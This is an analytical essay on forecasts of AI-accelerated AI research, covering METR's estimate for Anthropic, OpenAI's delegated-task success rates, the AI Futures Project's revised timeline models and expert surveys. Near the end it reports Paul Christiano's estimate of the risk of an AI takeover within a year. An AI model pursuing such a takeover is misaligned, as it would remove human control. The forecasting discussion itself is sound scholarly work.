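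The volume of code can be counted without relying on anyone's impression. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the productivity gain, assuming a line of code was still worth as much as before. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

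### From uplift to acceleration

Uplift is how many times more productive AI makes a worker or a team. Acceleration is how many times faster the models improve. Uplift is one cause of acceleration, but the acceleration it produces is usually much smaller than the uplift itself.

Eight times as much code of the same quality would raise research output less than eightfold, because research also takes reading, planning and judgement. If code and everything else matter equally, and AI speeds up only the code, the uplift in research output per person is a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

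Researchers also need chips for experiments, and AI that helps them work faster doesn't provide more chips. If software progress grows with the square root of research labour when the number of chips is fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes software improve about 1.7 times as fast. We again assume that half of all progress comes from training compute, which keeps growing at its old rate. Eight times as much code then makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, the average of 1.7 and 1.

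The result depends heavily on how much progress labour can produce without more chips. The table repeats the last two steps for three levels of uplift. The right-hand column shows the results if progress grows only with the fourth root of labour.

| Uplift for all research work | Acceleration, square root | Acceleration, fourth root |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

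An uplift of 12 could be compatible with METR's estimate if it were real and applied to everyone's entire job. METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. But an answer of 12 is also consistent with an acceleration of 1.4, so it is only weak evidence for the estimate.

Redwood Research uses a stricter definition, in which an uplift of 4 means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff worked four times faster at everything, including meetings. Greenblatt thought a value that high was very unlikely for Mythos. He estimated that it would speed up progress by 75%, which is above both figures in the table, so he assumes that faster researchers can get more from the same chips.

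Forecasters had mostly expected a smaller speedup than METR estimates. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Research engineering is only one part of research, so this implies only a small overall acceleration. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR's central estimate is well above that, though its plausible range starts at 1.3.

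### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives success rates by how long the task would take a person. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March.

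Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Google has published a similar chart for its own work. The technology writer Ramez Naam used the two companies' figures to estimate that AI's 80% time horizon in real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about three hours. That is about 11 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 20 times his figure for Google. The true gap is probably wider, because METR's tests can't measure the horizons of the strongest models.

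Agents can have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and still complete nearly half of all three-hour tasks. Fitting METR's success curve to Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, which is eight times the 80% horizon instead of the usual five. As tasks get longer, the success rate therefore falls more gradually than it does on METR's test. One would expect this if the agents are reliable at some kinds of work and poor at others, because even a short task may be of a kind they often fail.

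Naam's figures are therefore a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of task that an employee can safely delegate. They are a weaker objection to the claim that AI is accelerating research, because a researcher can save a lot of time with an agent that often fails. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and 15 minutes to explain to an agent and check afterwards, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. If the agent succeeds 23% of the time, the task takes the researcher about 2.6 hours on average, a speedup of 1.2 times. At 46% it takes 1.9 hours, a speedup of 1.6 times, and at 80% it would take 51 minutes, a speedup of 3.5 times. The speedup is smaller if failures are hard to detect, and errors in research code can go unnoticed for weeks.

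OpenAI's figures also give a first indication of whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. On METR's usual curve, raising the success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of a given length requires the time horizon to double about 1.7 times. The rise took seven months, which implies a doubling time of about four months, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023. The flatter curve that fits Naam's estimate implies about three months. AI performance on real work at OpenAI therefore seems to be well behind the benchmarks but improving at least as fast as METR's trend since 2023.

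If the gap stays constant and horizons double every 131 days, a factor of 11 corresponds to a delay of about 15 months, and a factor of 20 to about 19 months. Either delay would substantially change a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027, but only modestly change a forecast for the 2030s.

Two data points can't establish a trend, and these come from tasks that staff chose to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. People also learn which tasks agents are good at and stop delegating the others, which would raise the success rate even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same sample of past tasks.

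The company figures also describe different stages of the same process. OpenAI's task data show what agents can finish alone, while METR's study estimates how fast people and agents together produce better models. Anthropic could double its pace of progress even if its agents had an 80% horizon of only minutes, provided that people caught the mistakes and chose the next experiment. An Automated Coder would have to work without that help from human engineers. Naam's reliability figures are therefore more relevant to forecasting that milestone, while METR's estimates are more relevant to the speed of progress until then.

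## Models that combine assumed thresholds with measured trends

A forecaster who wants to turn measurements like these into a date for superhuman AI has to assume how capable an AI must be to count as superhuman, and how the trend will change before AI reaches that level. The AI Futures Project has published forecasts of this kind, and revised its models repeatedly between April 2025 and November 2026. It usually explained why, so readers can see how much of each change came from new data and how much from new assumptions.

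### The timelines model behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast the superhuman coder (SC). The first is the time-horizon extrapolation from the first section, for which Lifland set the threshold at ten years and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. They added about four months because an SC must also be 30 times faster and cheaper than a person, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they have released. They also assumed progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research.

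Lifland and Jurkovic also had to estimate whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. One reason to expect shorter doublings was that METR's doubling time had already fallen, though the recent figure came from few data points. Another was that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects. They weren't sure this second reason applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

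If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less, n doublings take

t = 10d × (1 − 0.9^n)

However large n gets, t stays below 10d. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10d months, and the AI passes every threshold before then.

The example from the first section had a horizon of 4 hours and a doubling time of 4 months. The table shows how many months it takes to reach three thresholds if only the first doubling takes 4 months.

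| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | 24 | 36 | 54 |
| 6,000 hours | 27 | 42 | 69 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland's ten years) | 29 | 49 | 89 |

With shortening doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Tripling the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 hours adds less than two and a half months to the forecast, compared with six months with constant doubling times. Starting from a current horizon of 15 minutes instead of 4 hours adds about five months, compared with 16.

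The doubling time still matters as much as before, because it multiplies the whole result. But the choice of shape can make the 2,000-hour date a year earlier or a year and a half later. The 10% change per doubling is also an assumption. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the AI would reach 2,000 hours after about 29 months, and if each were 15% shorter, after about 20.

If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, it reaches Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds more than two years apart. If each doubling takes less time than the last, it reaches them about eight months apart and becomes infinite at the end of 2028. This helps explain why the method gave both forecasters a median of 2027 although they disagreed so much about what a superhuman coder needs.

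### The second method: gaps after a benchmark

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR had also timed people. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores over time and estimated that AI would match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. They then listed what an AI with that score would still lack, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress.

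| Remaining gap | Lifland's median (months) | FutureSearch median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to more than six. The median of the total would be somewhat higher, because each gap could turn out much longer than expected. Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for task length and for cost and speed than for the other gaps. The largest disagreement was over how hard it would be for AI to work from a vague description with no tests to check the results, which is much the same issue as the gap between benchmarks and real work.

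This method gave Lifland a median of 2028. His overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside both models, was 2030, and FutureSearch's was 2033. In May 2025 he updated both models after feedback, which moved their medians to 2029 and 2030.

The gap estimates assume research continues at its 2024 pace, so the result also depends on how much AI speeds it up. The model's developers later found a bug in how the code calculated this speedup. They had meant to interpolate the benefit of AI, which is the progress multiplier minus 1 because a multiplier of 1 means no benefit, but the code interpolated the multiplier itself. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the value halfway through, interpolated on a log scale, should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting the bug would have moved the model's median about nine months later.

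### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Under that assumption, measurements of current AI barely affect the forecast date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, even an AI with a horizon of a millionth of a second would pass every threshold within 45 months. Titotal also pointed out that many curves fit METR's few data points, and that these curves soon diverge. More broadly, titotal objected that people might base major life decisions on a model whose complexity hid how little evidence supported it.

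Lifland and Jurkovic accepted some of the criticisms but defended the general approach. One argument for a curve that bends upwards is that an AI able to complete any project a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also argued that people who ignore explicit models still have to act on some view of when AI will arrive, and usually examine that view less carefully.

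I think titotal was right about the model's sensitivity. The argument about infinite horizons implies that the curve must eventually bend if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10% per doubling is the right amount. The reply about decisions is stronger, but it only supports using a model whose main assumptions are easy to see.

The measured trend also had less influence on the scenario than its use in the time-horizon model suggests, because the AI 2027 team had formed its views on timelines and written most of the scenario before METR published its results. The model served more as a check on those views than as their source.

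### The December 2025 model

The group replaced both methods and its separate takeoff model with the AI Futures Model. The new model first relates METR's time horizon to effective compute to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need. It then simulates how quickly effective compute grows, including AI's contribution to research. Once the AC is reached, the most important input is how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

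According to the AI Futures Project, its new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than its old one. A significant part of the difference came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it. Those lower estimates were a modelling judgement, not a sign that AI had become less capable, and there was little direct evidence that the speedup was either large or small.

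The shift varied by author. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader summarized it as a move from 2027 to 2031, and one of Lifland's co-authors replied that his own was more like 2027 to 2029. He also said he was eager for real-world data on AI's speedup before full automation, to compare with the model's predictions. METR's study of Anthropic provided an estimate of that speedup eleven months later.

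The new model did not resolve whether successive doublings of the horizon get shorter. Its date for an Automated Coder remained very sensitive to that assumption, as well as to the present doubling time and the required horizon.

### April 2026: new data and a lower threshold

The first update moved the forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project adopted version 1.1 of METR's test and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. Kokotajlo changed his to 4 months and lowered the required horizon from three years to one.

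The bare formula gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. With a 4-hour starting horizon and constant doublings, the shorter doubling time makes Kokotajlo's date about 16 months earlier, and the lower threshold then makes it another six months earlier. More than a quarter of the change therefore comes from the threshold, which is a judgement about what is required. In the full model, the changes made his median only about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

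The group also considered the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached an annualized rate of over $2.5 billion nine months after release. Some AI company researchers the group respected still expected automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave their views a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

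### August 2026: uplift and revenue

In August the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives to the time horizon, and gave uplift the most weight. The group did not know which horizon was enough, and was also troubled by how strongly people disagreed about the shape of the curve.

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is U0 today, the excess over 1 doubles every d months and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U*, the time left is

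t = d × log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one of his inputs at a time.

| Changed input | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
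| Threshold of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4, as in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range from a METR experiment | May 2029 |

The threshold now matters much less than it did for time horizons, where Lifland and Jurkovic's choices differed by a factor of 80. But the present uplift is hard to measure, and using the two sources in the table leads to dates 20 months apart. The experiment probably underestimates the gain, and the staff survey probably overestimates it. The group's switch to uplift is still progress, because it replaced an uncertain assumption about the future with a measurement of the present that is also uncertain but that better studies can improve.

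The doubling time is uncertain for similar reasons. Anthropic's surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The paper lengthens this to 3.5 months because the April survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. But the September figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the April figure is a geometric mean, so some of the growth may come from the change of method. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

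The group found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which was rising by about 15 points a year. They extended this relationship to the revenue they thought a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, a threshold that was again a guess. They expected revenue growth to slow soon, to five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, as well as on how capable its AI is.

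The three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors and made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the methods aren't independent, because one person chose the inputs to all three and they all used the same model of how fast effective compute grows. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

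The authors still disagreed widely after adjusting for what the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in 2025, forecasting a superhuman coder in 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and he was glad he had. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

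Starting with the August update, all of the group's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The group had never settled whether to assume this or to forecast what would actually happen, and some members had already been assuming it. Comparisons with earlier dates are therefore inexact, even for the same milestone.

### Using the scenario as a yardstick

The group also uses its top-down scenario, AI 2027, as a bottom-up measure. It compares events with the scenario's predictions, estimates how fast they are unfolding relative to the scenario, and extends the remaining timeline to match that pace.

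*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If that pace continued, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The estimate depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered a worse indicator. By August, newer data had raised the overall range to roughly 70–90%. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

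Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on track, and so was the scenario's early-2026 section on coding automation. The mid-2026 section did worse. In it, China's government combines the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this. The scenario put China six months behind the best American models, close to the authors' estimate of seven.

Stretching the scenario's timeline like this assumes that the measured pace will continue through a takeoff that hasn't begun. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected the pace to fall as growth in training compute and staff slowed, not counting any help from AI. The method also can't show whether the scenario's later steps are right, since events so far have tested only the early ones.

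### November 2026: a result the model had nearly ruled out

METR's central estimates in its study of Anthropic were that progress was twice as fast overall and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Five days after METR published the study, Lifland and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%.

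Under the square-root assumption from the previous section, an acceleration of 1.7 would require AI to make researchers nearly six times as productive. In August, Kokotajlo had assumed a much smaller uplift of 2, and that was for coding, which is only part of research.

The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive, using five simple methods and a filtered version of its model.

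| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each capability point on software research | July or December 2027 |
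| Davidson's toy model | The feedback from better AI to faster software research | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs. For uplift per ECI point, the later date assumes Anthropic employees' reports are accurate. The earlier one assumes AI gave no meaningful help a year before, so all the speedup is recent and the trend is steeper. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, and the SAR date is inferred from that.

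The extrapolations of research taste and automation levels are conservative in that they leave out any further speedup of progress from AI, although this feedback should strengthen as AI improves. The labour uplift method leaves it out too, but the self-reports it uses may be too optimistic.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because the labour uplift and automation methods both use data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate for the same company determines the filter. If Anthropic's recent progress is a temporary surge, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will shift together.

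### How the filter works

The filtered forecast uses the August model with the same ranges of inputs, but keeps only the simulations that matched an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median retained simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. The model gives an earlier date than the straight-line extrapolation partly for this reason and partly because automation keeps speeding up progress in the model.

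If a model is basically right, filtering its runs like this is a standard way to learn from a surprise. But the runs that passed this filter come from a small part of the model's input range, where several inputs had unusually high values at once. If the model missed 1.7 because its structure is wrong, those runs could match November's figure for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 poorly.

The filter also leaves out the uncertainty in the 1.7 figure. If AI causes 80% of the extra speed, METR's plausible range for the overall pace corresponds to an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.2 to 2.1. A forecaster who had given 1.7 less than a 4% chance before seeing such an imprecise estimate should now estimate a value below 1.7, which would give a date later than February 2027 but still earlier than the August forecast.

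The forecast depends on the growth rate of AI-driven acceleration as well as its level. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the filtered forecast later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 implies. But 1.2 is also roughly the low end of METR's range for October, and if the true October figure was that low, AI's contribution had hardly changed since May.

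To find out why their model had been wrong, the forecasters considered different inputs and changes to its structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They therefore changed their forecasts before they knew what to fix in the model. This is reasonable when the evidence is strong enough, but the new dates come partly from a model they know has failed an important test and partly from simpler extrapolations.

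### The new forecasts

All the authors now expect a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They considered many kinds of evidence, but METR's report influenced them most. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland says his median for a SAR had been about 2030. Mowshowitz agrees with moving the forecast earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

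The AI 2027 team also compared the 1.7 with their scenario and found that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of it. That is hard to reconcile with the August comparison, in which most measures were behind. The scenario doesn't reach this level of acceleration until the spring of 2027, around the time OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. No real company has one, and OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

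One explanation is that people get much more research out of unreliable AI than the scenario predicted, in which case the acceleration can come before the abilities do. Another is that METR's central estimate overstates AI's abilities. The two explanations have opposite implications for 2027, and the public data can't yet distinguish them.

### Disputes over the November update

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), a detailed criticism of the update, argues that the group has underestimated the role of computing power for experiments. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but didn't rule out experiment compute as an explanation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that twice the usual amount of experiment compute would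 by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused some of that gain. But chips cost money and take time to install, so this part of the feedback can't speed up as easily as software can.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers several times more productive. In Greenblatt's model, AI would have to make each researcher about 7 times as fast for progress to be 1.6 times as fast. If that were so, Tadepalli calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working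 about 1.3 times as fast and to overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

This is a useful check because the question is about a trade-off instead of a multiple. But it concerns a different company, and it compares frontier AI with GPT-5.2, which was already helpful, so it leaves out whatever researchers had gained by then. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was probably higher, though not by much. Multiplying 1.12 by the 1.24 from extra experiment compute gives an acceleration of about 1.4. This is within METR's plausible range but well below its central estimate of 2, so these two causes would explain METR's result only if the true acceleration is near the low end of that range.

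Even if METR is right about Anthropic, its study provides little evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, faster AI research produces TED-AI after SAR. People who expect a longer wait often think that AI will need data from other fields, which automated AI researchers can't easily collect. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings give these people no reason to change their minds. The 35–65% forecast for TED-AI therefore depends much more on the model's assumptions than the SAR forecast does.

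Davidson draws a similar line between reaching full automation and what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

- **From capability to labour.** A moderate rise in capability recently produced a large increase in AI's research labour, so he now thinks this step is much stronger than he did before.
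- **From labour to total research effort.** Labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of chips. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears later.
- **From effort to capability.** Some recent progress came from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made improvement easier. He takes this as slight evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought.

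His second step relies on METR's attribution to AI. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its experiment compute, researchers may have avoided a chip shortage because they had more chips, and the past year would be much weaker evidence about what happens when labour grows but the number of chips doesn't.

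## What researchers and forecasters expect

A model can include only what someone has turned into numbers. Forecasters who rely on judgement can also use experience that is hard to quantify, such as knowing which parts of a research job AI still does badly. But it's hard to tell how much weight they gave each consideration, so their reasons matter as much as the dates they predict.

### Interviews with AI researchers

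Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. The other five came from elsewhere in the technology industry and from nonprofits.

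Seventeen described much the same path. AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research projects while people set the direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles by itself. One company researcher thought that a model that is really good at coding is already close to being good at machine learning research. AI 2027 puts its milestones in the same order, but the scenario had been circulating among AI researchers for months, so the agreement isn't independent support for it.

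They were less sure about the last stage. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas and often expected the latter to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

Most company researchers saw a clear path forward through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, though one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a doctoral student's work. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews.

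Company researchers explained the divide by saying they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and one said colleagues might call anyone who raised the subject a crackpot. These explanations are partly about social pressure, so the divide is weak evidence of who is right.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, finding some of them through papers on recursive self-improvement and through participants' recommendations. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept, so 17 out of 25 isn't an estimate for the whole field.

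Some interviewees named checkable signs that would change their minds. One suggested AI writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. By the following April, Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten a 16,000-line toolkit in Epoch AI's MirrorCode test. Another named a time horizon of 40 hours and guessed it was five doublings away. At METR's 131-day doubling time, it would arrive in mid-2027.

### A question with an assumed milestone

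A pilot survey from August 2025, run by METR (2025) with the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how to separate a milestone from its consequences. The respondents were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events but aren't AI specialists.

Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then answered again under several assumptions about what AI could do by 2027.

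| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the 20% and the 8%, followed by a rise in forecasters' estimates to 18% under the assumption, but does not specify that the 18% is the superforecasters' estimate. The experts hardly changed theirs.

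If M is the milestone and A the acceleration, then

P(A) = P(M) × P(A given M) + P(not M) × P(A given not M)

If the superforecasters thought the acceleration impossible without the milestone, their answers imply a 44% chance of the milestone, since 0.44 × 18% is 8%. If they thought it possible without the milestone, the implied chance is lower. Either way, their 8% combines doubt that AI will do long research projects well with doubt about what would follow. The experts' nearly equal answers could mean that they considered the milestone almost certain, or that they thought it made little difference. (Group medians don't have to obey the formula exactly, so this is only a rough guide.)

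When both groups assumed that AI would reach the milestone, the gap between their forecasts of rapid acceleration shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, so most of their disagreement was about whether AI would reach it. Even then, both groups thought there was only about a 20% chance that progress would triple in time. A forecaster who expects AI to master month-long projects in 2027 therefore still needs a separate argument for a fast takeoff.

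The choice of milestone matters too. Assuming that AI beat people at day-long research tasks gave the participants little new information, because many already expected it by 2027. When they assumed instead that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts among them thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

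The two groups disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

Only 18 people participated, so a few different answers could have shifted these medians considerably. METR's later finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either, since it covers one company, uses a different baseline and has a central estimate of two, not three.

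### A larger panel

Larger surveys give much later dates than the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined general AI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen would move the experts' overall median to the late 2050s.

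The panel's short-term forecasts underestimated progress. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. At a 131-day doubling time, getting there from 3.1 hours would take only about six months. These misses are a good reason to give the 2050 date less weight, especially as the panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic. Still, someone can underestimate progress in software and be right that AI will take decades to master every office job.

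### Forecasts since November 2026

That study, along with AI's recent results in mathematics, led several prominent forecasters to revise or restate their views. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast that has featured many AI researchers. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. The table compares their forecasts with Zvi Mowshowitz's.

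| Forecaster | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | Recent trends, then an assumed feedback loop |
| Patel | AI that matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 | An analogy with mathematics, then the same loop |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, with something close to one likely by the end of 2028 | Mostly observed trends |
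| Erdil | About a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, with a median of 2040 for full automation | Doubt that the loop would run far on fixed resources |

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports Christiano's reasons, which were that AI had become much better at research in mathematics and computer science over the previous two months, and that data from METR and Anthropic suggested the pace of progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. He also said progress had been much faster than he used to predict.

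Doubling the pace gives only two years of ordinary progress in one year. Reaching superintelligence that soon requires automation to keep increasing the amount and quality of research labour, which Christiano thinks could compress ten years of progress into one. The trend supports his view of where AI is now, but most of the progress still needed for superintelligence depends on automation continuing to speed up research.

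Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes how AI went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving, in 88 hours, a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He concedes that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking important new questions. But he argues that this matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that improve models, whether or not anyone understands why they work.

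Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation by the end of 2027 plausible. Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

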